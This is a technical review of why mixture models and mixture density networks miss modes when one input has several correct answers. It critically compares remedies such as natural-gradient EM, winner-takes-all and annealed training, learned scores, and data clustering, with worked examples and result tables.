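The balancing penalty made the experts almost as different as the two diversity methods did, even though it does not compare them. The model with biases had the most similar experts but the second-highest score. Orthogonal router vectors gave very different experts and the lowest score, which He and colleagues attribute to a badly skewed load. Adding a balancing rule to that method would have tested their explanation. In these models, low similarity between experts was not enough to produce better predictions.

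## Why do mixtures miss modes when one input has several right answers, and which remedies help?

A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the correct answers. If an input has two separate right answers, their average may lie between them and be wrong. A mixture can put a component on each answer, but likelihood training sometimes settles on a mean fit, in which one broad component covers several modes. The best-tested remedy in this section rescales the training steps so that weak components learn faster. Balance and diversity penalties have much less evidence behind them, because they do not compare the components with the modes.

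### Mixture density networks

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, proposed a model for such problems. A single neural network reads the input $x$ and outputs the weight $p_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_i$ of every component:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,\mathcal N\!\left(y;\,\mu_i(x),\,\sigma_i(x)^2 I\right),\qquad \text{loss}=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

A mixture density network uses the same likelihood as Jacobs and colleagues, except that the network also learns the widths. Bishop points out that the two methods have different purposes. Jacobs and colleagues wanted simple experts to compete for parts of a task, whereas a mixture density network describes the whole distribution of answers.

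Bishop gives the example of a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The hand can reach many points in two ways, with the elbow up or down. If both are equally common in the data, a least-squares network averages the two sets of joint angles, which straightens the arm. For a target 0.9 from the base, the hand then ends up at 1.0.

In another test, Bishop generated 1,000 points from $x=t+0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus noise and trained networks to recover $t$ from $x$. Middle values of $x$ each have three possible values of $t$, and a least-squares network fitted them badly. A mixture density network with three components found all three branches. Its components had comparable weights at $x=0.5$, but at 0.2 and 0.8, where there is one answer, only one component had a significant weight. Five components gave almost the same results as three.

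A mixture still gives the least-squares prediction if the user takes its mean, so Bishop suggests taking the centre of the component with the largest weight instead.

### Two modes and one broad component

The simplest case has targets near −1 and +1, equally likely, with a spread of 0.1 around each and an input that gives no clue which will occur. The best single Gaussian has its centre at 0 and a variance of $1+0.01$. Its average loss is

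$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\times1.01)\approx1.42\text{ nats}.$$

Two components, one on each mode, do much better:

$$\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\times0.01)\approx-0.19\text{ nats}.$$

The loss can be negative because a narrow density can exceed 1. The next table adds two other fits, with the entropy of the weights in nats.

| Fit | Loss | Entropy of weights |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow component, on +1 only | 99.1 | 0 |
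| One broad component at 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Two identical broad components at 0, equal weights | 1.42 | 0.693 |
| One narrow component on each mode | −0.19 | 0.693 |

The first row shows why a single component spreads out. Ignoring half of the targets lowers the likelihood far more than fitting both modes poorly does.

The third row is a stationary point, the symmetric trap again but with learned widths. The gate's gradient is zero because the components are identical. The average gradients for the centre and the width are

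$$\frac{p_i\,\mathbb E[y]}{\sigma^2}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_i}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\mathbb E[y^2]}{\sigma^2}-1\right)=0,$$

because the targets average 0 and their variance already equals $\sigma^2$.

Random starting values break the symmetry only slightly. If the centres are at −0.1 and +0.1, the component on the right has a responsibility of 0.55 for targets near +1 and 0.45 for targets near −1, so their pulls on it almost cancel. Moving the centres apart to $\pm h$ without narrowing the components makes the fit slightly worse, because the mixture is then wider than the data. If the variance also falls by $h^2$, the loss falls by about $0.16h^4$, which is only 0.000016 nats when $h$ is 0.1. Training can therefore stay near the mean fit for a long time even though a much better solution exists.

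### Traps with three or more modes

With three or more modes, training can get stuck permanently. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves that the likelihood of mixtures with equal weights and fixed widths can have bad local maxima even when the modes are far apart. Take targets near 0, 10 and 100, each with a spread of 1. Three components can settle with one near 5 and two near 100. Moving one of those two so that 0 and 10 each have a component would cut the average loss by about 8 nats. But the components near 100 have practically no responsibility for targets near 0 or 10, so no gradient pulls them there.

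In *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Chen and Xi (2020) prove that when modes are well separated, every local minimum of the loss combines two kinds of error: single components that cover several modes, and several components that share one mode. A mixture can therefore have redundant components and still miss modes.

A balancing penalty would not help in this example. If the mixture could learn its weights, they would be about 2/3 for the component near 5 and 1/6 for each of the other two. The penalty would push all three weights towards 1/3, which would misstate how often each group of targets occurs and leave the centres where they are.

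Adding components is a more promising remedy because it raises the chance that at least one starts near each mode. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) studies this approach for expectation–maximisation with gradient steps. According to the summary of current theory in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026), if the modes are far enough apart, training from a random start finds all of them, with a group of components on each, and prunes the redundant ones. However, convergence is slow at the end because several components on one mode can trade places with little change in the loss. These results concern plain mixtures with fixed widths and no input, so they are only a guide to mixture density networks.

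### Why weak components recover slowly

In a mixture density network, gradient descent moves a component's centre in proportion to

$$\frac{r_i\,(y-\mu_i)}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If a component with a weight of 0.01 assigns the target the same density as the rest of the mixture does, its centre moves a hundredth as far as it would if it had all the weight. Its gate score also recovers slowly, as in any softmax mixture.

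The division by $\sigma_i^2$ also makes it hard to choose a learning rate. Near the good solution of the two-mode example, the average gradient for a centre is 50 times its distance from the mode (a weight of 0.5 divided by a variance of 0.01). Plain gradient descent then overshoots further with each step if the learning rate exceeds 0.04. Near the mean fit the multiplier is only 0.5, so a learning rate low enough for the end of training makes progress very slow at the start.

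### Natural-gradient expectation maximisation

*Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) addresses both difficulties. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the predicted distribution rather than the parameters. Moving a centre by 0.1 hardly alters a Gaussian of width 1, but shifts one of width 0.1 by a full standard deviation. The method divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures this sensitivity.

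The Fisher information of a mixture has no simple formula. Chen and colleagues replace it with that of a model in which one knows which component produced each target, the same device that expectation–maximisation relies on. This version separates into one block for each component and one for the weights. For a centre, the value is $p_i/\sigma_i^2$, so the step becomes

$$\frac{r_i\,(y-\mu_i)/\sigma_i^2}{p_i/\sigma_i^2}=\frac{r_i}{p_i}\,(y-\mu_i).$$

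The ratio $r_i/p_i$ is the component's density at the target divided by the whole mixture's density there. A component with twice the mixture's density gets a multiplier of 2 whether its weight is 0.25 or 0.01. The gate scores use the same ratio, and the step for each score is its own $r_i/p_i$ minus the average ratio over the components. The network then backpropagates these rescaled gradients as usual.

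Cancelling $\sigma_i^2$ lets one learning rate suit both broad and narrow components. Chen and colleagues argue that it also helps the method escape local minima in which a broad component covers several modes, because it amplifies that component's gradient. This argument is incomplete, since the average gradient at a local minimum is zero and rescaling doesn't change it. Larger steps can help training leave the flat region around a saddle, or escape a shallow minimum through the randomness of individual examples. They are also risky, because when a component with a weight of 0.01 is the only one that explains a target, its multiplier is 100 and a few examples can produce very large steps.

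### Tests with a known answer

The first test by Chen and colleagues fits two components directly to points from two well-separated Gaussians in a plane. The second trains a network on two sine curves, $\pi\sin x$ and $\pi\sin(x+\pi)$, where each target comes from either curve with equal probability. The ideal weights in both tests are one half each, which gives an entropy of 0.693. The table gives the entropy of the learned weights, averaged over five runs.

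| Test | Learning rate | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 0.1 | 0.010 ± 0.00 | 0.660 ± 0.03 |
| Two Gaussians | 0.01 | 0.687 ± 0.01 | 0.691 ± 0.00 |
| Two Gaussians | 0.001 | 0.669 ± 0.02 | 0.692 ± 0.00 |
| Two sine curves | 0.001 | 0.416 ± 0.38 | 0.693 ± 0.00 |
| Two sine curves | 0.0001 | 0.555 ± 0.31 | 0.693 ± 0.00 |
| Two sine curves | 0.00001 | 0.413 ± 0.38 | 0.693 ± 0.00 |

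With two Gaussians, ordinary training collapsed only at the highest learning rate. A lower rate of 0.01 avoided the collapse but took over 5,000 steps to converge, compared with about 500 for the natural gradient.

On the sine curves, the averages combine runs that succeeded with runs that failed completely. If two of five runs put all the weight on one component and the other three found the ideal weights, the mean would be 0.416 and the standard deviation 0.38. With one failure in five, they would be 0.554 and 0.31. The reported figures match these values almost exactly, so ordinary training probably succeeded in about ten of its fifteen runs. The natural gradient succeeded in all fifteen.

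Entropy alone cannot show that the components cover the modes, since two identical broad components also score 0.693. But in these tests the natural gradient improved likelihood and mode coverage as well as component use. It generally reached a lower loss faster, and in the plotted run it placed one component on each curve, whereas ordinary training covered both curves with a single broad component.

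### Larger and real data

Chen and colleagues next trained networks to predict the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from its label. A digit can have many styles, so one label has many right answers.

| Components | Gradient | Loss | Entropy of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary | −1,393 ± 178 | 0.207 ± 0.22 |
| 3 | Natural | −1,530 ± 101 | 0.454 ± 0.15 |
| 10 | Ordinary | −1,470 ± 148 | 0.456 ± 0.32 |
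| 10 | Natural | −1,601 ± 146 | 0.688 ± 0.00 |

The average loss fell by more than 130 nats in both settings, but the difference could be partly chance because there were only five runs each and the results varied widely. In the example images, the natural gradient gave sharper digits in different styles, while the components from ordinary training looked blurred and alike. The entropy of 0.688 is about what two equally weighted components would give, so most of the ten evidently had little weight. Coverage is hard to judge because no one knows how many styles the mixture should find.

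They also tested four optimisers on three small regression tasks. The table lists the test loss with the ordinary gradient first, then with the natural gradient.

| Optimiser | Robot arm | Energy use | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −1.67 → −1.73 | −3.09 → −3.29 | −0.67 → −0.39 |
| KFAC | −1.64 → −0.69 | −0.96 → −0.43 | 1.24 → 1.15 |
| Muon | −1.80 → −1.84 | −2.68 → −3.19 | −0.24 → −0.19 |
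| Soap | −1.93 → −1.96 | −3.99 → −4.18 | −0.79 → −0.48 |

The loss improved in seven of the twelve comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results on house prices to overfitting, but their summary omits the two clearly worse results with KFAC, an optimiser that already corrects for curvature.

A second measure, the distance from the target to the nearest component's centre, improved in eleven of the twelve. With Adam, it fell by about half on the first two tasks. This measure ignores the weights, so a mixture can score well by spreading its centres widely, even if it gives the one nearest the target almost no probability. On real data, the method usually moves some component closer to the target but does not reliably improve the likelihood. It adds negligible computation, with 10,000 updates taking 9.4 seconds instead of 9.3.

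### Balance and diversity terms in forecasting

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Let Experts Feel Uncertainty*, add penalties to a mixture that forecasts retail sales. Each of its four experts is a recurrent network that outputs a mean and a variance. Training does not use the likelihood. It minimises a distance between the predicted mixture and a target distribution built around each observed value, plus two penalties:

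$$\text{loss}=\text{MMD}^2+\lambda_1\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)+\lambda_2\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two distributions through the similarity of points drawn from them. The second term is the variance of the four average gate weights, which equals Shazeer and colleagues' importance loss divided by $n^2$, or 16 here. The third term penalises cosine similarity between the experts' internal representations $e_i$. Because the cosine is not squared, this term favours opposite representations over perpendicular ones. Neither penalty uses the predicted means, so two experts with very different representations could still forecast the same value.

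The model had a root-mean-square error of 3.311, compared with 3.418 for a single recurrent network of the same type. But a simpler model, LightTS, had a lower mean absolute error (2.795 against 2.919), and another recurrent network had a much lower percentage error (103 against 141), although Zhou and colleagues describe one of their own models as the best on that measure.

The study does not test the model without the balance term or without the diversity term. The 3 per cent gain could equally come from having four networks, the new training distance, the constructed targets, or the noise and higher temperature in the gate. The reported errors are all for single predictions. The study therefore does not show whether either penalty improves the likelihood or the coverage of modes, or even makes the model use its experts more evenly.

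*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov et al., 2026) casts doubt on a related penalty. It re-examines a model that predicts how long someone will watch a short video. Watch times have several modes because people tend to skip at once, stop partway, finish or replay. The original model combines an exponential component for skips with several Gaussians, and penalises low entropy in the component weights for each input.

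Despite the entropy term, several Gaussians often merged, and in some cases all but one or two had almost no weight. Adding Gaussians barely changed the predictions. The model ordered 65.9 per cent of pairs of views correctly by watch time, compared with 70.7 per cent for plain squared-error regression.

Gulevskaia and colleagues removed the entropy term, which had rewarded even weights, and the rule that tied every Gaussian's centre to the mean of the exponential. They started the Gaussians at evenly spaced centres to keep them from merging, and separated the decision to skip from the length of a longer view. Their version ranked views more accurately than the simple baselines in their tests, and its mixtures were more stable even without the entropy term.

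An entropy term can also distort correct weights. If two modes have true probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a reward of 0.1 times the entropy raises the best weight for the rarer mode from 10 to about 12 per cent. The term pushes the weights towards equality on every input, whether or not the answers are equally likely. It also cannot separate identical components, whose weights may already be equal.

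### Discarding surplus components

Byrski, Tabor and colleagues (2025), in *CEC-MMR*, take the opposite approach and let the model drop components. Their method, based on cross-entropy clustering, replaces the mixture's sum with a maximum. With the logarithm that a likelihood needs, which their printed objective omits, the loss is

$$-\log\max_i\; p_i(x)\,\mathcal N\!\left(y;\,\mu_i(x),\,\sigma_i(x)^2\right).$$

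Only the component that best explains a target learns from it. In the two-mode example, this helps in two ways. The loss for two identical components at 0 is 2.12 nats instead of 1.42, because it counts only one of the two half-weights, so the model can lower its loss by giving one component all the weight. And if the centres start at −0.1 and +0.1 with equal weights and widths, each component learns only from the targets on its own side and moves straight to its mode.

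If one broad component fits every target best, the other is never corrected, its weight shrinks, and the mixture stays fitted to the mean of the targets. After training, the method sets any weight below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest. The user must choose the threshold in advance, which Byrski and colleagues name as the main limitation. Starting with ten components, the method kept nine for a zigzag curve and six for an ellipse.

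With 20 components, the average log-likelihood was higher than a mixture density network's on all five small data sets reported. For example, it rose from −2.74 to −2.33 for Boston house prices and from −2.76 to −0.66 for the drag on yachts. Byrski and colleagues calculate these averages over the entire data set, so they may include training examples. The largest gain, from 1.21 to 7.80 on wine ratings, is the least informative because the ratings are whole numbers, and a component can raise its density without limit by narrowing around one of them. Gulevskaia and colleagues saw similar spikes in the watch-time model, so they do not choose models by likelihood.

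The method had a lower test error than a mixture density network when predicting songs' release years (5.8 years against 9.6), but a slightly higher one when predicting hourly bicycle rentals (41.0 against 39.5). Its training error on the rentals was less than half the network's (13.8 against 28.9). Byrski and colleagues do not explain how they choose a single prediction from the mixture, and choosing the component nearest the target would lower the error. The method may well improve likelihood, and it reduces component use by design. The only evidence that it covers modes better comes from plots of simple shapes.

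### Dividing the data before training

Huang (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering*, separates conflicting examples before any network sees them. Two examples conflict if their inputs are close but their outputs are far apart, which the method measures by

$$\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|}{\|x_i-x_j\|}.$$

For inputs of 0.50 and 0.51 with outputs of +1 and −1, the ratio of the output difference to the input difference is 200. If the outputs are 1.00 and 1.02, the ratio is 2. The algorithm starts each cluster with one random example, then adds each remaining example to the cluster where its largest ratio with any member is smallest. One network learns to predict the cluster from the input, and a second learns to predict the output from the input and the cluster.

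Huang tested this on artificial data in which five or ten fixed random networks each supplied one right answer for every input. The error is the squared distance from the model's single prediction to the nearest right answer. These figures are for the larger prediction network and the most data.

| Cluster labels | Error, 5 answers | Error, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| True source of each answer | 0.094 | 0.163 |
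| Clustering | 0.189 | 0.243 |
| Random | 1.082 | 1.193 |
| None (plain regression) | 1.335 | 1.530 |

Clustering removed most of the error that comes from averaging, even though the most common source supplied only 36 per cent of a typical cluster when there were ten answers. A cluster need not match a true source to be useful, because it can follow one source for some inputs and another for others without containing conflicting answers to the same input.

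However, the error measure does not show whether a model finds all the answers. A model that always gave the first of the ten answers perfectly would have zero error while missing the other nine. Huang does not report a likelihood or compare the method with a mixture density network. The clustering also compares every pair of examples, which takes about 3 million comparisons for 2,500 examples and 500 billion for a million.

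In *Beyond the Mean*, Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026) propose another alternative to mixtures that also gives each input only one answer. They consider mixture density networks too unstable, and cite earlier reports of collapse by Makansi and colleagues, who proposed a form of winner-takes-all training instead. The loss in *Beyond the Mean* combines the ordinary prediction error with the distance between the distribution of all predictions in a batch and that of all targets. On complex data with two modes, the paper reports a 45 per cent lower divergence between these distributions.

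That can help when the right mode can be predicted from the input, as when a model predicts whether an image will be easy or hard to classify. When it can't, as in the example with targets at −1 and +1, a model can match the batch's distribution of targets by predicting +1 for an arbitrary half of the inputs and −1 for the rest. But the mean squared error is then about 2, twice that of always predicting 0, and each input still gets only one of its two right answers.

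## Does training only the best-fitting component recover the missing modes?

Training only the best-fitting component often recovers the missing modes, but not reliably. This method, called winner-takes-all training, updates only the component whose prediction is closest to the target, so components tend to settle near different answers. However, a component whose prediction is never the closest doesn't learn, and the predictions alone don't show how likely each answer is. Sharing the early updates among several components helps with the first problem, and learned probabilities help with the second.

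### How the predictions spread out

For an input $x$, a network makes $n$ predictions $f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x)$ and trains on the smallest of their errors:

$$\text{loss}=\min_k\|y-f_k(x)\|^2$$

Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in an Uncertain World*, describe winner-takes-all training as an extension of k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. In winner-takes-all training, the centres are outputs of a network, so they can vary with the input. At the best solution, each prediction is the average of the targets it wins.

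In the example with targets near −1 and +1, two predictions that start close together on either side of 0 therefore move straight to separate modes, as in the clustering method of Byrski and colleagues.

Predictions can separate even when the target distribution has no separate modes. For example, if the targets are spread evenly between −1 and 1, two predictions settle at −0.5 and 0.5. If there are fewer predictions than modes, at least one prediction must still average more than one mode.

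Rupprecht and colleagues tested the method on simulated videos of a car that approaches a junction and leaves by one of three exits. A network that made a single prediction produced an image with a faint car at every exit. A network that made three predictions put the car at a different exit in each image. Once the car had begun to turn, all three images showed it at the same exit.

They also predicted the positions of people's joints in photographs. The best of ten predictions located 62.8 per cent of body parts correctly, compared with 59.7 per cent for a single prediction. This comparison favours the larger set, because choosing the best of ten requires knowing the right answer. In their example image, a mixture density network with five components put 98 per cent of its weight on one pose and 1.9 per cent on another, which left almost none for the other three.

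### A component that never wins

Suppose the targets are −1 and +1, equally often. Component A predicts 0 and component B predicts 10. A is 1 away from both targets, while B is 9 away from one and 11 from the other. A fits both targets best, so only A is trained, and its gradients from the two targets cancel on average. B gets no gradient and stays at 10, so the model has one unused component and another that predicts the mean of the targets.

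B would have won the targets at +1 if it had started below 2. Randomising the order of the examples does not help, because A always stays between −1 and +1, where it is closer than B to both targets. B is starved of updates in the same way as experts in top-k layers, except that the winner depends on the target rather than on a gate. In a real network the components often share layers, so A's updates can still change B's prediction.

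### Letting more than one component learn

Rupprecht and colleagues relax the rule by giving the winner a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and dividing $\varepsilon$ equally among the other components, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They also drop each prediction at random 1 per cent of the time so that another can win.

In the worked case, B now gets 5 per cent of the pull from each target, so it drifts towards their average, 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls below 2 after about 320 steps and starts to win the targets at +1. The predictions then separate, but they stop at −0.9 and +0.9 because the far target still pulls on each. A third component that won nothing would settle at 0 and predict a value that never occurs. Rupprecht and colleagues saw this effect at the junction, where a prediction of a car at one exit still showed faint cars at the others.

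*Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (Makansi, Ilg and colleagues, 2019) avoids the lasting pull with an "evolving" method. The method first updates every component fully on every target, then reduces the number of winners in stages until only the closest component learns. In the worked case, B falls below 2 after 16 steps instead of 320. Both predictions approach 0, and when only one winner remains, they separate and reach −1 and +1.

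They compared the methods on simulated scenes in which a car and a pedestrian meet at a crossing, with 40 predictions of where each would be 20 frames later. The earth mover's distance is the average distance the predicted probability would have to move to match the true distribution. They calculated it with every prediction weighted equally.

| Training | Error of the nearest prediction | Earth mover's distance |
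|---|---|---|
| Plain winner-takes-all | 6.96 | 3.94 |
| Relaxed | 7.94 | 2.82 |
| Evolving | 9.84 | 1.89 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Plain training produced the single prediction closest to the target, but its predictions as a whole represented the possible outcomes worst. In the scene that Makansi and colleagues plot, the pedestrian should wait for the car. Evolving training predicted this, but the plain and relaxed versions placed the pedestrian on the crossing regardless of the car.

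A second network then groups the 40 predictions into a mixture of four Gaussians, and the two networks train together on the likelihood. This gave an earth mover's distance of 1.57 and a loss of 8.33, compared with 1.83 and 9.20 for an ordinary mixture density network. The ordinary network had also started with evolving training but still often lost modes when training switched to the likelihood, so a good starting point was not enough. On drone footage of a university campus, the two-stage method had a loss of 9.33, compared with 9.71 for the mixture density network. A simple map of probabilities for each pixel did almost as well, at 9.35.

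### Annealing the assignment

Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024), in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning*, replace the single winner with weights that depend on distance and a temperature $T$:

$$q_k(x,y)=\frac{e^{-\|y-f_k(x)\|^2/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-f_j(x)\|^2/T}}$$

This is the formula for responsibility when the gate weights are equal and $T=2\sigma^2$. Each training step computes the weights, holds them fixed, and moves every prediction towards the target in proportion to its weight. The temperature falls towards zero during training, so the weight gradually concentrates on a single winning prediction.

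At a high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and all the predictions gather at the average target. They begin to separate when $T$ drops below twice the variance of the targets along the direction where they vary most. For targets at −1 and +1 the variance is 1, so the critical temperature is 2. Above that temperature both predictions settle at 0, but below it that position is unstable and any small difference between them grows. At a temperature of 1 they settle at about −0.96 and +0.96, and they approach −1 and +1 as the temperature falls to zero. When the variance depends on the input, the predictions separate at a higher temperature for inputs whose targets are further apart.

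The right starting temperature depends on the starting distances. In the worked case, a temperature of 3 is above the critical value, but B, at 10, gets less than a hundred-billionth of the weight and stays stuck. At a temperature of 100, B gets 23 to 31 per cent of the weight.

Perera and colleagues conjecture that slow enough cooling keeps the predictions at the best solution, but they do not prove it for network training. They illustrate annealing with 49 predictions for targets in three clusters. Plain training left some predictions unused and relaxed training pulled predictions towards the overall average, while annealing avoided both problems.

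### Learning how likely each prediction is

Winner-takes-all training places the predictions but does not estimate how likely each one is to be right, so a prediction for a rare answer looks as credible as one for a common answer. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) adds a score $\gamma_k(x)$ for each prediction. The network learns this score by classifying whether component $k$ won each target. After training, the score estimates the probability that the right answer lies closer to that prediction than to any other.

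Scores improve the probabilities but do not recover missing modes. In the worked case, B never wins, so it gets a score near 0. B's prediction is then no longer misleading, but A still predicts 0 with a score near 1.

Letzelter and colleagues tested the method on locating sounds. The network receives a recording with up to three overlapping sources and makes five predictions of the directions the sources are in. The table gives angular errors in degrees for recordings without echoes. For methods without scores, all five predictions count equally.

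| Training | Scores | Nearest prediction, up to 2 sources | Earth mover's distance, up to 2 sources | Nearest prediction, up to 3 sources | Earth mover's distance, up to 3 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 6.5 | 44.4 | 10.4 | 41.8 |
| Relaxed | No | 10.9 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 28.4 |
| Three winners per target | No | 7.5 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 25.1 |
| Plain | Yes | 7.2 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 20.8 |
| Relaxed | Yes | 8.8 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 20.0 |

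Adding scores to plain training cut the earth mover's distance by half or more and barely changed the error of the nearest prediction. Relaxed training improved the overall distribution a little further but moved the best predictions away from the sources. The relaxation was strong, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The version with three winners used three throughout training, so the study does not test the evolving method.

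No collapse occurred in these experiments, even with plain training. Letzelter and colleagues believe the variation between training examples prevents collapse in practice. A component that loses on one recording may win on the next, unlike B in the worked case. Winner-takes-all training can therefore starve a component but does not always do so.

When there was only one source, extra predictions worsened the scored model's earth mover's distance, which was 7.0, compared with 4.0 for a network with a single prediction. With up to three sources, going from 5 to 20 predictions nearly halved the error of the nearest prediction, from 11.3 to 5.8, but raised the earth mover's distance from 20.8 to 22.6.

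A set of scored points still has no likelihood, because it is not a density. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, place a Gaussian on each prediction after training. They cut each Gaussian off where another prediction becomes closer, then rescale it so that its region keeps the probability given by the score. They use validation data to choose one width for all the Gaussians. As the number of predictions grows, the estimate approaches the true distribution whatever the width. The proof assumes that training has found the best solution, so it does not cover components that are stuck.

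### Choosing from a list of answers

When the answer is a word or a product instead of a position, the winner is the component that gives the right answer the highest probability. In slides for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Letzelter describes a relaxed version for language models, in which each training text goes mainly to the model that assigns it the highest probability.

Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026), in *COMPOTE*, apply annealing to a system that predicts a shopper's next purchase. A shared network feeds several output heads, which are the components here, and each head gives every item in the catalogue a probability. If $p_m(y)$ is the probability that head $m$ gives to the item bought, the loss is

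$$-\tau\log\sum_m p_m(y)^{1/\tau},$$

which becomes $-\log\max_m p_m(y)$ as the temperature $\tau$ falls to zero.

This loss rewards balanced use without a separate penalty. At the best solution, each head covers its own section of the catalogue. If that section holds a share $Q_m$ of the probability, the head can give each item in it its true probability $q_y$ divided by $Q_m$. The average loss is then

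$$-\sum_y q_y\log q_y+\sum_m Q_m\log Q_m=H(q)-H(Q).$$

The first term is fixed by the data, so the loss is lowest when the entropy $H(Q)$ is highest, that is, when the heads share the purchases as evenly as possible. With three heads on video-game data, each head won between 32.0 and 34.4 per cent of the test purchases.

The next table compares the method with alternatives of the same size. The score is NDCG as a percentage, which is higher when the purchased item appears nearer the top of a list of five. Similarity is the average cosine between the heads' outputs.

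| Model | Musical instruments | Industrial and scientific | Video games | Similarity of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger head | 2.34 | 1.71 | 3.78 | – |
| Every head trained on every purchase | 2.28 | 1.60 | 3.78 | 1.00 |
| One head chosen by a gate | 2.28 | 1.64 | 3.78 | 1.00 |
| Compote | 2.45 | 1.92 | 4.01 | 0.58 to 0.64 |

The gated model's heads all gave essentially the same output. Compote's heads gave distinct outputs, and it ranked purchases better on all three data sets. The comparison does not include plain winner-takes-all training, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from annealing.

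Castres Saint Martin and colleagues also let an oracle that knows the next purchase choose the best head, which raised the video-game score from 4.01 to 7.78. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the heads contain complementary information, because each head covers about a third of the catalogue, so knowing the right head already rules out most of the competing items. Even an arbitrary division of the catalogue would give some gain.

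The method ranks each item by the highest score that any head gives it, which can obscure how likely each item is. Suppose there are two heads and only two possible purchases, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. Each head can specialise in one item and give it a probability of 1, so the common and rare purchases rank equally. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues therefore advise against using too many heads.

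### Experts that select their own data

Blessing, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Information Maximizing Curriculum*, keep the gated mixture but change what each expert has to fit. They train simulated robots to imitate demonstrations, where averaging two ways round an obstacle could mean hitting it. A single expert chooses weights $w_t$ over the training examples, adding up to one, to maximise

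$$\sum_t w_t\log p(y_t\mid x_t)+\eta H(w).$$

The first term puts more weight on examples that the expert predicts well, and the entropy term spreads the weight across many examples. The best weights are proportional to $p(y_t\mid x_t)^{1/\eta}$.

In the two-mode example, a narrow component that covers only the mode at +1 has a very high loss under the likelihood. Under this objective, the expert can give the targets near −1 almost no weight, with an entropy penalty of only $\eta\ln2$. If the expert can adjust its width, covering one mode precisely is better than covering both broadly when $\eta$ is below about 3.3.

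With several experts, the entropy term applies to their combined weights, so the experts together should cover all the data. Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute each expert's share of the total weight on every example. The shares for one example add up to one.
2. Set the expert's new weight on the example to its share multiplied by $p_i(y_t\mid x_t)^{1/\eta}$, where $p_i$ is the probability density that expert $i$ gives to the target.
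3. Train the expert on the weighted examples.

When one expert has nearly the whole share of an example, the other experts give that example almost no weight and learn from different ones. Expectation–maximisation also divides each example between experts, but its weights add up to one, so the experts together have to account for every example. In this method the weights need not add up to one, so an example that no expert fits has little influence on any of them. The gate learns from the final weights and does not decide which data the experts train on.

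The tests used 50 experts and ten runs. Variety is the entropy of the successful strategies, scaled so that 1 means equal use of all of them.

| Method | Obstacle course: success | Obstacle course: variety | Block pushing: success | Block pushing: variety | Table tennis: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 20% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 3% |
| Expectation–maximisation | 68% | 0.90 | 46% | 0.71 | 73% |
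| Diffusion model | 72% | 0.64 | 52% | 0.71 | 87% |
| Information Maximizing Curriculum | 86% | 0.93 | 52% | 0.65 | 87% |

The obstacle course has 24 routes. A variety score of 0.93 is equivalent to using about 19 of them equally often, and 0.90 to using about 17. Expectation–maximisation therefore already covered most of the routes, and the new objective mainly made the movements more successful. On block pushing and table tennis, the model trained with the new objective was about as successful as the diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. Its block pushing was slightly less varied than the diffusion model's.

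The mixture density network and expectation–maximisation both maximise the likelihood, so the objective alone cannot explain why the network found a single route and expectation–maximisation found most of them.

Blessing and colleagues also varied the number of experts. With one or five experts, expectation–maximisation averaged different movements and performed poorly. Their method ignored the demonstrations it could not fit and still succeeded often. Ignoring demonstrations is safer for a robot than averaging them, but coverage then depends on having enough experts.

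### Matching experts to several annotations

*Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) deals with images that people outline in different ways. In lung scans, for example, one radiologist may mark a nodule where another sees none. Each expert represents one kind of outline and adds random noise to produce small variations of it. The gate estimates how probable each kind is.

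The loss compares the model's outlines with the annotations through optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If $c_{ij}$ is the mismatch between prediction $i$ and annotation $j$, and $v_j$ is the annotation's frequency, the method chooses amounts $P_{ij}\ge0$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}c_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_iP_{ij}=v_j,\qquad\sum_jP_{ij}\le\gamma.$$

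When $\gamma$ is 1, each annotation goes entirely to its closest prediction, as in winner-takes-all training. Training starts with a smaller $\gamma$ and raises it to 1. Suppose three of four radiologists draw the same nodule and the fourth draws none. The nodule then has a weight of 0.75. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the closest prediction can receive only 0.5 of that weight, so another prediction must learn from the remaining 0.25. This limit works like the temporary cap of Eigen and colleagues. The gate learns to predict the total weight each prediction receives, much like a learned score.

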